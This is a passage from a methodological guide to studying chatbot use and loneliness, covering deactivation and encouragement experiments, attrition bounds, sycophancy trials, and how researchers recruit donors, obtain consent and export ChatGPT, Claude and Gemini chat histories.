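This is a rough figure, and Zhao and colleagues give a fuller analysis in their supplement. The 81% leaves out people who dropped out before the final survey. If none of them completed the break, the share falls to 214 of 306, or 70%, and the estimate becomes −0.14. The estimate can also err in the other direction, by overstating the effect on compliers. Someone who lapsed on day 12 counts as non-compliant, although 11 days without AI may have changed how lonely she felt, and dividing by the compliance rate attributes any such change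 to the compliers.

The last problem violates the exclusion restriction, the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through the behaviour being measured. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) relies on the same assumption to estimate the effect of students' AI use. The paper tests how much its definition of use matters by varying the threshold for participation between four and ten minutes. A team with dated chat histories could vary its definition of compliance in a similar way, for example by requiring at least 10, 12 or 14 days of abstention.

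Even a perfect calculation gives the effect only for compliers. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) describes them as a latent subgroup, meaning researchers can estimate the effect on them without being able to identify every member. A person in the control group who would have kept to a two-week break looks the same as one who would have given up on the third day.

### Who dropped out

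Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people can leave for reasons related to the outcome. In the Stanford experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the control group did not complete the final survey, even though the two-week group had the harder task. The $80 bonus may have kept that group in the study, while people in the control group had little left to earn once they had finished their one-day break.

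If both groups had started with 100 people, about 86 would remain in the two-week group and 74 in the control group. The remaining two-week group would include about 12 people who would have left if assigned to the control group. Nobody can tell which 12 they are. If they were unusually sociable, they could create a difference in loneliness between the groups even if the break had no effect.

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much this could matter. The researchers remove the surplus from the group that kept more people. As a share of those who stayed, the surplus is

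(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 = 13.5%

or about 36 of the 263 people in the two-week group. The researchers calculate the effect once without the loneliest 36 and once without the least lonely 36. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error. The method assumes that assignment to the two-week group made nobody more likely to leave. That is open to doubt here, since some people may have stayed for the bonus while others left because they wanted ChatGPT back.

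The published figures allow a rough estimate of how wide the bounds would be. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.5% from one end moves the average by about 0.25 standard deviations. Around an effect of −0.10, the bounds would run from about −0.35 to 0.15. Adjusting for loneliness at the start should narrow them. If 60% of the original spread remained, they would run from about −0.25 to 0.05, which still includes zero.

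These worst cases do not show that dropout produced the result. Zhao and colleagues assumed that, after adjusting for recorded characteristics, people who left resembled those who stayed. They also gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left, and found a similar effect. Both methods depend on having recorded the right characteristics. If participants had agreed at the start to let the team follow their ChatGPT use throughout, the team could at least have checked whether those who left were using it differently.

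### Did people keep using ChatGPT less?

Two weeks after the break ended, the researchers surveyed participants again and invited them to share ChatGPT usage metadata, which covered messages, sessions and time spent but not the text of conversations. The two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Its members also said they were using AI less, but the metadata did not confirm this. The table gives the difference between the groups on each measure, adjusted for use before the experiment.

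| Measure | Source | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent using AI | Self-report | −0.43 | < 0.001 |
| Intensity of use | Self-report | −0.28 | 0.001 |
| Messages sent | Donated metadata | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Time spent chatting | Donated metadata | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Sessions started | Donated metadata | −0.04 | 0.69 |

In the metadata, the two-week group's average time on ChatGPT fell by 68 minutes over two weeks, but this was not significantly different from the change in the control group.

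One explanation is that people told the researchers what they thought a successful participant would say, or came to see themselves as lighter users after the break. Another is that the survey asked about AI use, while the metadata covered only ChatGPT, so a participant who used Claude less would report a fall that didn't appear in ChatGPT's records. The 326 people who shared metadata may also have differed from the larger group of 442 who answered the survey.

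The estimates from the metadata are also imprecise. The 95% interval for time spent chatting, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1.0 to 0.8. This is consistent with either a large fall or a large rise, so the metadata neither support nor refute the self-reports.

Whether people really used AI less affects how to interpret the lasting difference in loneliness. If they did, that may be why they were still less lonely. If their use went back to normal, they may still have been less lonely because they had kept the habit of asking friends for help. But if they wanted to give the researchers good news, they may have understated both their use and their loneliness.

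The paper gives two counts for the follow-up survey. The results section reports 442 respondents, 233 from the two-week group and 209 from the control group. The methods section reports that 433 of the 500 people who completed the main experiment's final survey also completed the follow-up. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the other nine may have missed the final survey and still completed the follow-up.

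### Giving people a chatbot that the researchers run

Researchers can also build a chatbot on a company's model and give different participants different versions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* to study sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to affirm whatever a user thinks. Their five studies included a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults.

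All the chatbots in that experiment ran on the same version of GPT-4o. One was instructed to agree with and support the user. For the neutral version, a second pass through the model removed any validating language from its replies. A third challenged users' reasoning. A fourth group of participants had no chatbot and completed only the first and last surveys.

Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over the three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 personal topics, which the researchers had designed around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement from a chatbot could do the most damage in such cases, so these topics made a difference between the chatbots easier to find. For the same reason, the difference may be smaller in everyday conversations.

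The sycophantic chatbot had little or no effect on most measures compared with the neutral one. Its users were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Their preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. They spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

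The researchers assigned the style of reply at random, so they can attribute these differences to it. Both groups had a chatbot, so the experiment did not test the effect of having one at all. The neutral version also differs from an ordinary assistant, because standard models tend to be sycophantic and the researchers had to remove validating language to make it neutral.

In another trial, by Canadian researchers, students chatted with a bot, texted another first-year student they did not know, or wrote a one-sentence daily journal entry (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, though the chatbot did reduce negative mood compared with journaling. Anyone planning such a trial therefore has to decide what the control group will do, since that choice can affect whether the chatbot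 appears to help.

Researchers who run their own chatbot have an exact record of what participants said to it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants in a longitudinal study of sycophantic AI. They found that models built to take a particular perspective led people to hand over more of their personal judgements to the AI. The chatbot people are given therefore affects what they ask, so researchers who want to measure its full effect should not adjust for differences in what people ask.

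This record does not cover participants' own chatbot accounts. If Jonas gets a neutral chatbot for the study but asks ChatGPT for sympathy every night, his results are poor evidence of what happens without sycophancy. With his consent, the team could use his ChatGPT history to see how much personal advice he sought before the study, whether he asked ChatGPT for any during the three weeks, and whether he asked more often afterwards.

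### Asking people to use an assistant more

In an encouragement design, researchers encourage a randomly chosen group to use something, such as by sending reminders, giving free access or asking directly, but let each person decide whether to use it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports a sample of 12,365 in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

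The encouraged group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. This agrees with the Stanford experiment, in which people became less lonely after giving up assistants. But the French control group had no daily task, so the researchers may have measured the effect of thinking about personal problems every day as well as the effect of talking to AI. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) lists rumination as one way the conversations might do harm, but people can also ruminate without a chatbot. A second control group that kept a journal on the same topics would have helped separate the two effects.

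*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did give its control group a daily task. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They did this on an average of 6.6 days a week, and the researchers found no significant difference in loneliness between the groups. The control task, the choice of chatbot or the participants may explain why the result differs from the French one.

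Fréget and colleagues' main estimate is the effect of being asked to have the conversations. To estimate the effect of the conversations themselves, a team also needs to know how many people had them because they were asked. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), states that both groups kept private notes of the days they discussed personal matters with AI. At the end, participants reported the number of days, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

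Participants who exaggerate how well they complied can make the conversations look less harmful than they were. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group and 10% of the control group say they talked to AI about personal matters on most days, and the encouraged group ends up 0.05 standard deviations lonelier. The estimated effect on compliers is 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 standard deviations. If donated histories showed that only 40% of the encouraged group had done so, and the control group's figure stayed at 10%, the estimate would rise to 0.05 ÷ 0.30 = 0.17.

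Encouragement designs need many participants because people who ignore the request dilute the difference between the groups. If only half comply, the difference is half the effect on those who do, and the team needs four times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone complied. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people at the final survey, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. Asking thousands of people for their chat histories may be impractical, but a team could ask a random subsample and use their histories to correct the compliance figures for everyone.

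### Why ordinary use of a commercial model is hard to isolate

None of these experiments estimates what ChatGPT does to someone who keeps using it. Participants in the Stanford experiment were paid to give up every major assistant at once. Some of the benefit may have come from the break itself, and two weeks of asking colleagues for help cannot undo any effects of a year without asking them. The French participants used commercial products, but they talked about personal matters daily because researchers had asked them to.

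Ibrahim and colleagues controlled the chatbot much more closely, which took their study further from ordinary use. Their participants followed a schedule and a list of topics, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. They ran the experiments between January and April 2026, so for part of that time they were studying a model that OpenAI had already removed from ChatGPT.

Only the company could isolate the effect of one model in ordinary use, by randomly changing the model behind existing accounts. Outsiders could pay a random half of a group of ChatGPT users to switch to Claude for a month, then collect exports from both services to check who switched. But those who switched would also leave behind their old conversations and anything ChatGPT had remembered about them, so a rise in loneliness might reflect the loss of a familiar assistant more than any difference between the models.

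## Recruiting donors and asking for consent

Outside researchers can study chat histories only if enough people agree to donate them. Where a team recruits donors and what it promises them limit the comparisons it can make later.

### Where to find donors

The organisers of a probability panel draw its members at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a register of addresses. Such a panel is the best place to recruit for a study of effects, because it may hold members' earlier loneliness scores and the team can compare those who donate with those who decline. The main drawback is the panel's small size. If 40% of a panel's 5,000 members use ChatGPT every week and a fifth of those donate, the team gets 400 donors and has nobody else to ask.

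A paid online panel is quicker. Karnam and colleagues recruited all 300 of their donors through Prolific, which let them invite only people who had said they used ChatGPT. But panel members choose to sign up, so it is hard to say what population they represent. Of the donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. The hour at which a study opens can also affect who takes part. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in three countries, and 71% of them lived in the United Kingdom, partly because the survey opened during the British morning. Releasing places in batches through the day would reduce this imbalance.

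People who answer surveys for money may let ChatGPT answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues looked for this in the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers. About 68% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study, but it appeared in only 1% of their submissions, so the risk to a loneliness questionnaire is probably small.

Campus recruitment is cheap, and universities hold grades that students can agree to have linked. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed full exports from 36 undergraduates who had responded to flyers and received $10 each. The researchers collected no demographic details and kept no record of which student had supplied which file. This protected the students, but nobody can link their chats to grades or a second survey. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar campaign that paid donors $10, plus $2 for each friend they referred,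 up to five friends. These researchers also collected no demographic details, and could only guess from where the flyers hung that the sample leaned slightly towards science and engineering. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so referred donors add less information than the same number of strangers.

To study rare harms, a team has to seek out the people affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth to find people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The study obtained 19 usable sets of chats. These can show how such conversations unfold, but not how common they are, and journalists probably hear about the most dramatic cases. For a case-control study, a team could recruit both patients with a confirmed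 diagnosis and comparable patients without it through a clinic.

### Whom to screen in and what to pay

Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which made sense for studying how people's use changes over time. These requirements would be a problem for a study of loneliness, because they exclude people who use ChatGPT rarely or gave it up after a week, and the study would need those people to compare with heavy users.

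Narrow criteria also increase the number of people a team must screen. The donors in Sehgal and colleagues' study came from an earlier project that required weekly use and an account at least a month old, and 2,884 of 4,600 people qualified. Cheng and colleagues wanted people who regularly brought personal questions to ChatGPT or Claude and had held more than 50 conversations. Only 139 of the 932 people who started their survey qualified, and 52 of those finished the study. At those rates, a team that needs 500 eligible people must screen about 800 under the first set of criteria and 3,350 under the second. The team should ask how often people use an assistant before revealing the threshold, since some will otherwise change their answers to qualify.

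Payments for chat histories have been modest. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for conversations, $2 for a survey, $3 for other files, and $1 each for lists of shared conversations and ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Payments like these give someone short of money a reason to send files she would rather keep private. Paying per message would be worse, because she would lose money for every private message she removed.

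Whether donors who change their minds still get paid matters as much as the amount. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reproduces a consent form that offered a $75 gift card for about two weeks of chatting with a study chatbot and an hour-long survey, but nothing to anyone who withdrew early. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, participants could edit their transcripts, refuse to share the originals and still receive full payment. The second rule is better for private chats. If Marta opens her export and finds her separation described in detail, she should be able to stop without losing her pay. The team has to budget for paying some people who send nothing.

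### When to ask and what to offer in return

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and asked for their chats at the end of the survey, so they had well-being scores for the people who declined as well as for the 237 who shared chats. Karnam and colleagues gave their survey after the donation, so it covers only donors. Asking for chats after the survey is usually better, if the first page of the survey mentions the request. Otherwise people may answer intimate questions without knowing that the team hopes to link their answers to their chats.

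The export may take a day or more to arrive, so donors usually have to come back. Cheng and colleagues gave participants instructions for requesting their data and asked them to return the next day or a few days later. A program then analysed their chats and showed them five screens of charts about their own use, illustrated with their own prompts. Participants agreed that the charts were accurate (5.9 on a seven-point scale) and useful (6.0), and that they had learned something new (6.1). All 52 raters had finished the study, so the scores don't measure whether the promise of charts persuades anyone to donate.

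Charts can also change the behaviour a team wants to study. After seeing theirs, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. If the team studying Marta showed her such charts at her first upload, she might ask ChatGPT for less advice over the next three months, or become more self-conscious about why she asks. The team should promise the charts at the start and deliver them after the last survey.

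### What a consent form has to say

A form for a linked study has to cover more than an ordinary survey form. Marta's might tell her that:

- the team will receive her messages and their dates for the past two years, but not her profile details or uploaded files
- it will join them to her panel answers and, if she ticks a separate box, to her prescription records
- a program will label every message, and two researchers will read a few hundred messages to check the labels
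- an outside company runs the labelling model, may store the text for 30 days and may not train on it
- the team will delete her messages three years after the project ends
- she can have everything deleted until a stated date, after which the team cannot remove her from published results.

Researchers should name each set of records, because donors learn little from a general phrase. Sehgal and colleagues' form, for example, mentioned a "coded identifier" and "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories. The form should also say plainly whether people will read the conversations. To check their classifier, two members of Karnam's team labelled 50 conversations by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Cheng and colleagues did not collect the text. Their donors downloaded a file containing only the program's labels and sent that to the researchers.

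Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the chats, in an education workspace whose data OpenAI does not use for training. They argued that this disclosed nothing new, since donors had already given OpenAI the conversations. That argument holds only when the same company runs both the assistant and the classifier. Cheng and colleagues accepted chats from ChatGPT and Claude, and their main classifier was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Donors to such a study need to know that a company they never chose may process their messages.

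Donors can withdraw their chats only if the researchers can find them. The undergraduates who donated for $10 did so anonymously, so the researchers had no key to find a particular student's chats. A linked study must keep such a key for a while, so it can offer a real right to withdraw. The consent form should distinguish between leaving future surveys and deleting chats already sent, because some people will want only to leave the surveys.

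*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen) surveyed 267 American chatbot users and found that they seldom read privacy policies, so donors may not read even a clear consent form. Before the upload, a team can check donors' understanding with two short questions, such as whether a person may read some of their messages, and explain again to anyone who answers wrongly.

### All of a history or parts of it

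With all-or-nothing consent, each donor's record is as complete as the export, but some people refuse to donate because of one conversation. Letting donors withhold parts may keep those people in the study, but the records will then have gaps that are unlikely to be random.

Choice by period is the easiest to handle, because the team knows which months are missing and can leave them out of its calculations. Sehgal and colleagues similarly counted only studies that fell between a worker's first and last visible ChatGPT messages, so that they would not mistake missing records for a lack of use. But if donors choose the months, Marta may withhold the spring of her separation, when her use and her loneliness both changed. Using the same period for everyone avoids this, though a short period leaves out the earlier use needed for a before-and-after comparison.

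To let donors choose which topics to share, a program must sort the messages on each donor's device before she consents. If it misses some messages about her health, she sends messages she meant to keep private. The effect of withheld messages on the analysis depends on the research question. When donors withhold medical chats, a study of homework loses little, but a study of emotional support may lose the conversations whose effects it is trying to measure.

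Letting donors choose which conversations to share gives them the most control, but it can also distort a measure the most. Of Marta's 400 messages, 40 asked for personal advice, or 10%. If she removes 20 of those, the share falls to 20 out of 380, or 5.3%. If the loneliest donors remove the most, any link between advice-seeking and loneliness will look weaker than it is. The team can limit this distortion by asking permission to keep the date of each removed message without its text. It then knows that Marta sent 400 messages, of which 20 are hidden and 20 of the readable ones ask for advice, so the true share is between 5% and 10%.

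Dynamic consent, which comes from biomedical research, lets participants see how researchers use their data and change their choices over time. A donor could share her chats for one project and refuse the next, or withdraw her health records but leave her chats. The dataset can therefore change between two runs of the same analysis, so researchers need to record which version produced each result. They also need to tell donors that changing their choices later will not alter published results.

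### What people say they would share, and what they do share

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short invented scenarios each, which produced 9,000 judgements. In each scenario, someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had been told or asked, and whether anyone had anonymised the chats or removed personal details.

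On average, participants rated the sharing 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. Sharing without telling the user scored 4.2 points lower than asking for consent in advance. Leaving personal details in lowered the rating by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise lowered it by 1.4. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about whether the 2.0-point drop is statistically significant, but its standard error of 0.6 suggests that it is. Ratings were no higher for university researchers than for a big technology company, and the purpose made no detectable difference.

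Tran and colleagues conclude that consent and other safeguards matter more than who receives the data. But the safeguards had small effects, and telling people without asking them scored only 0.4 points below asking, which is no clear difference. Even with consent, anonymisation and personal details removed, their model predicts a rating of about 41 for sharing all conversations with a hospital to improve users' experience of AI. These ratings concern data that somebody else passed on, so they do not show how many people would upload their own chats to a study they had chosen to join.

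A Swiss experiment came closer to a real decision. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had participants ask a chatbot at least two questions about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked them to donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. Participants saw a label summarising how the system handled data, a dashboard where they had to set their own terms, both, or neither. The dashboard had four questions, about what to share, for what purpose, where to store it and for how long.

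| Condition | Participants | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |

Neither feature had a detectable effect on whether people agreed. The odds ratio was 1.02 for the label (95% interval 0.38 to 2.75) and 1.46 for the dashboard (0.53 to 4.00). Wildemann and Ambach also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and concluded that there was no effect. That conclusion is too strong, because 90% of people agreed without a dashboard, and the dashboard's interval allows for a rate with it anywhere from 83% to 97%. The label also failed to make people feel better informed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what better information would do.

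The dashboard made people feel more in control, and they used it. Of the 102 who saw it, 74% would share full conversations, 68% allowed only academic research and 60% wanted their data deleted once the research was done. A team that accepted only full conversations and kept them indefinitely would be asking for more than many of these willing people chose to give.

Overall, 92% of participants agreed to donate a few questions they had just typed for the study. Of the 120 who explained their choice, 17% mentioned that the data were not personal. The donation was also simulated, which participants learned only at the end. The 92% excludes the 79 people, out of 291 who started the study, who did not finish it.

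Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, tested emotional framing with real donations, though of calendar data rather than chats. They showed 24 unpaid graduate students, in three groups of eight, charts of their own institutional calendars and then asked for the anonymised data. Five donated after seeing only their own patterns, seven after seeing themselves compared with other students, and three after seeing students as a whole. The last two groups differ by 50 percentage points, but with so few people chance could easily account for the gap (p = 0.12). They estimate that they would need about 54 participants to detect a difference of that size.

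Asking for years of private chats is different from any of these requests. About a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 shared chats, but reluctance alone does not explain the gap between that figure and the Swiss 92%, because the participants, the effort and the pay also differed. A team with access to a large panel could learn more by randomly assigning members to be asked for their whole history, the past three months, or a history from which they may remove conversations, and then counting how many in each group actually upload a file.

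## Getting the chat history out of the account

Marta's chats are in an account that OpenAI runs, so the research team cannot fetch them itself. She has to ask OpenAI for a copy or let a program on her computer read them. The choice of route affects which messages reach the team and how many of the people who agreed to donate end up doing so.

### The right to a copy

People in the European Union can request their chat histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives them the right to know what personal data a company processes about them and to receive a copy. Article 20, the right to data portability, is narrower and covers only data that a person has provided and that the company processes automatically, either under a contract or with the person's consent. The company must supply these data in a structured, machine-readable format, and the person may pass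 them on to someone else, such as a research team. Companies normally have a month to respond.

Articles 15 and 20 both cover Marta's own messages. Article 20 may not cover the assistant's replies, since she did not write them, though replies about her may count as personal data under Article 15. This rarely matters because ChatGPT's exports contain both sides of each conversation.

No federal law gives Americans a general right to a copy of their data. California and several other states have such laws, but Americans elsewhere depend on companies choosing to offer everyone the same export button. Of the 300 donors to InVivoGPT, the collection behind *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 149 lived in the United States. Karnam and colleagues describe all 300 donors as exercising their GDPR right of access, but the GDPR would not normally cover an American using an American company's service at home. In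 *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used the same export feature to collect histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A company can withdraw a voluntary feature more easily than one the law requires, so studies outside Europe are more vulnerable to changes in company policy.

### From request to upload

Marta signs in to ChatGPT, opens her settings, chooses "Data controls", clicks "Export" and confirms. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive. OpenAI sends her a download link by email or text message, which expires after 24 hours and works only while she is signed in to the same account. She downloads a ZIP file, extracts it and uploads the part the team asked for.

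The wait is often much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a website that accepts ChatGPT exports, tells users to expect a link within a few minutes to a few hours. But some donors won't have a link by the next day, and if a team asks them to return after a week, many links will have expired. It is safer to send a daily reminder until the file arrives, and to tell donors that they can request a new export if the link expires.

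Some willing donors cannot export their chats themselves. OpenAI offers no self-service export to users of its Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces, who have to ask whoever manages the workspace. This is a serious problem for a study of earnings or productivity, because a donor's personal account may contain little of her work. Students with ChatGPT Edu accounts can export only if their university's settings allow it, and OpenAI rules out exports from Edu workspaces that have arranged to keep their data in a particular region. The team should therefore ask about account type when screening donors.

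A donor can also lose access during a study. If her employer moves her personal account into a managed workspace, she may no longer be able to export her earlier chats. A panel study should collect an export at the start, even if it needs another at the end.

### What the files contain

The three main assistants have different export procedures. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes the one for Claude, and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* describes the one for Gemini.

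| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to ask | Settings or Privacy Portal | Settings, on the web or desktop app only | Google Takeout |
| Wait | Up to 7 days | Possibly a small delay | Hours to days, usually the same day |
| Emailed link lasts | 24 hours (settings route) | 24 hours, and may work only once | 7 days |
| Contents | Chats and other account data | Chats, account data and any voice recordings shared with Anthropic | Chats, generated media and uploads |
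| Known gaps | Chats already deleted | Original uploaded files | Gemini Live chats, if the user had turned off activity saving |

In the ChatGPT exports that Karnam and colleagues describe, each conversation and message has its own ID, along with the date and the model. The exports also contain the user's profile, her ratings of replies, and files that she uploaded or ChatGPT generated. Another file lists the conversations she has shared by link and, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*, includes their titles, so a donor who sends only this list may still reveal what she talked about.

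Exports can also contain material the donor never saw. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The files included the assistants' search engine queries and the results, as well as the finished answers. Google's *Export Gemini data* describes a separate tool that exports three draft replies to every prompt, although Gemini displays only one by default. A team measuring how much advice people read would have to discard the other two.

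Gemini's export is the easiest to request wrongly, because the box marked "Gemini" in Google Takeout covers only the user's Gems (customised versions of the assistant), while the chats are under "My Activity". The download is an HTML file, according to the University of Michigan's *Google: Export Gemini Chat History*, but Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini*, a set of community notes, explains how to switch to JSON, which programs can read more easily. The team's instructions should include a picture of the right boxes so that donors don't spend time obtaining a file the team can't use.

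Even the right file may not show where one Gemini conversation ends and the next begins. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025), a personal blog post, describes an export with one long list of questions and answers and no conversation IDs. This is one person's experience from last year, but a team can easily check it with a test account. If the IDs are still missing, the team can compare Gemini and ChatGPT by messages per day, but not by number of conversations.

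### When the format changes

OpenAI's older exports included a page called chat.html for reading the conversations. Newer exports replace it with a searchable viewer called index.html. Epoch AI's upload page lists three layouts for the data files: an older one with a single file called conversations.json, a current one that puts this file inside two folders, and one for large accounts that splits the history into numbered files.

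A program that looks for the old file may find nothing, which the team will notice at once. Reading only the first numbered file is a worse error. A user with 3,000 conversations split equally across three files would appear to have 1,000, while a user with 200 in a single file would lose none. The error is largest for the heaviest users, so it would distort any comparison of heavy and light use.

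Before each round of data collection, researchers should export the data from their own test accounts and run the program on it, including at least one account large enough that its export is split into several files. Amani and colleagues could not publish their donors' conversations but released mock data in the same format, which other teams can use for testing.

### Uploading the whole history

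For InVivoGPT, Karnam and colleagues built a donation website with instructions for requesting and uploading the data. Donors had to send their conversations but could choose whether to send their uploaded files, shared conversations and ratings. The researchers did not collect the profile file. This gave the team every donor's conversations without turning away people who would rather not send their photos or PDFs.

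InVivoGPT contains 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, each a prompt and its reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. Karnam and colleagues compared it with WildChat, the public collection of chats from a free website. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met InVivoGPT's entry requirements of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random 300 of those users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation and were active for 333 days, compared with 6.0 turns and 714 days in InVivoGPT. Some of the difference may arise because WildChat's users also had chats elsewhere, which the website didn't record. An export covers everything still stored in one account.

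If researchers have the whole history, they can correct a mistake in their program and run it again. But they also receive a lot of data they don't need, and some people will refuse to donate when they realise how much they are sending. Others never return after requesting the export, or give up when a large download stops halfway or the ZIP file won't open.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran a script on each donor's computer to remove personal details, such as names and email addresses, before the upload. They still received the text of 202,590 conversations, so they could classify them by topic and purpose. Text without names can still identify people, but this approach keeps the most obvious details off the research server with little effect on the analysis.

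### Selecting data in the browser

Port is an open-source program that extracts the relevant data on the participant's own device, following the workflow that Boeschoten and colleagues proposed. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes its use in a Dutch pilot that began in October 2024 with 15 humanities students. Through the pilot, Karin van Es and Dennis Nguyen of Utrecht University wanted to learn how students used ChatGPT in their studies.

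The students completed a short survey, requested their exports and opened them in Port, which runs entirely in the browser. Port discarded everything except the conversations, which it displayed in a searchable table. Nothing reached the researchers until a student clicked a button to share it. The university also promised in writing that nobody would force the researchers to hand over the data in a case of fraud or plagiarism.

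Van Es and Nguyen still received the conversations because they needed them for their study. Port can also send just a few numbers. A tool that works in the browser lets researchers collect less data, but participants have to check what a particular study extracts to know whether it collects less.

The process took between 30 minutes and an hour, and each student received a €15 gift card. A research assistant was there to help, which de Schipper considers crucial because some people find the process demanding. The pilot shows that Port can handle ChatGPT exports, but gives little idea of how many people would finish alone at home. That number could be low, since in a study of more than 900 German Facebook users, about 80% said they were willing to donate, but only around a third of those succeeded.

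The Data Donation Module (DDM) also filters exports in the browser and shows people the result before they consent. Zhao and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who built a different tool called CANDOR, used published descriptions to compare DDM with Port and several other tools. Researchers set up a DDM study through a web application, where they define the filtering rules and can add a questionnaire. Port uses a separate extraction script for each platform and can run with a companion system, Next, that handles storage and study administration. Either tool can keep or drop text. With both, someone has to write the rules for each assistant's export and update them when the format changes.

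Filtering in the browser makes errors hard to correct. If the program misreads some files and sends only dates and categories, the team has no originals to go back to when it discovers the problem. It has to ask every donor to repeat the process, and some will refuse or have deleted chats in the meantime. A pilot with a few dozen donors who agree to send their full text would catch many of these errors before the main study. Large exports may also be too much for an old laptop or phone to process.

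### Reading chats with a browser extension

For the first Character.AI donation study, Zhang and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that exported participants' conversations from the website as JSON files, without using a company export. Participants could review the file and redact anything sensitive. The export, review and redaction all happened on participants' own computers, and they uploaded the finished file at the end of the survey.

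With a browser extension, participants don't have to wait for an email, so they can finish the survey and the donation in one sitting. The extension can also work on a service whose own export is slow or lacks data the researchers need. But people have to install it, which excludes those who use only a phone and deters those who don't want a stranger's program reading their browser. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extension probably favoured people with better digital skills.

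Participants chose which conversations to share, so a month missing from a file might mean that someone had stopped using Character.AI or had left those chats out. An extension can distinguish the two by recording how many conversations it found and how many the participant removed.

Extensions also need maintenance, because a website redesign can stop them from finding the messages. The Chrome Web Store's *Chatbot Data Donation Tool* page lists an extension from the study's lead author that had reached version 7.1 by November 2025, some months after the study. A team should plan for repairs during data collection and record which version each donor used.

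### Sharing only counts and dates

A study of how much people use an assistant may not need the text of their conversations. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of people's awareness of the environmental impact of language models, participants loaded their exports into an online notebook, ran a few lines of code and reported only the number of queries, so the researchers never saw the conversations.

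Participants may find this easier to accept, but they have more to do, and anyone who has never run code may give up at the first error message. They can also mistype the result or make one up. The instructions told them to upload a single file, conversations.json, so anyone whose history is split across several files would now get the wrong total. The instructions also said the file would be kept "locally", but notebooks in Google Colab, the service the researchers used, normally run on Google's computers. A web page that counts the messages in the browser and sends the totals directly would be easier and more private.

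Dates and counts were enough to check whether people in the Stanford deactivation experiment used ChatGPT less after their break. The team studying Marta would need more detail, because it has to know whether she asked for personal advice.

### CANDOR's two servers

CANDOR is a system for studies that need the content of people's data. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with Dona, a tool for WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram messages that keeps the times and lengths of messages but always removes their text. Dona's data can show whether two friends write equally often, but not whether a message is supportive or hostile. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should collect the least intrusive data that can answer their question, and that for some questions this includes the text.

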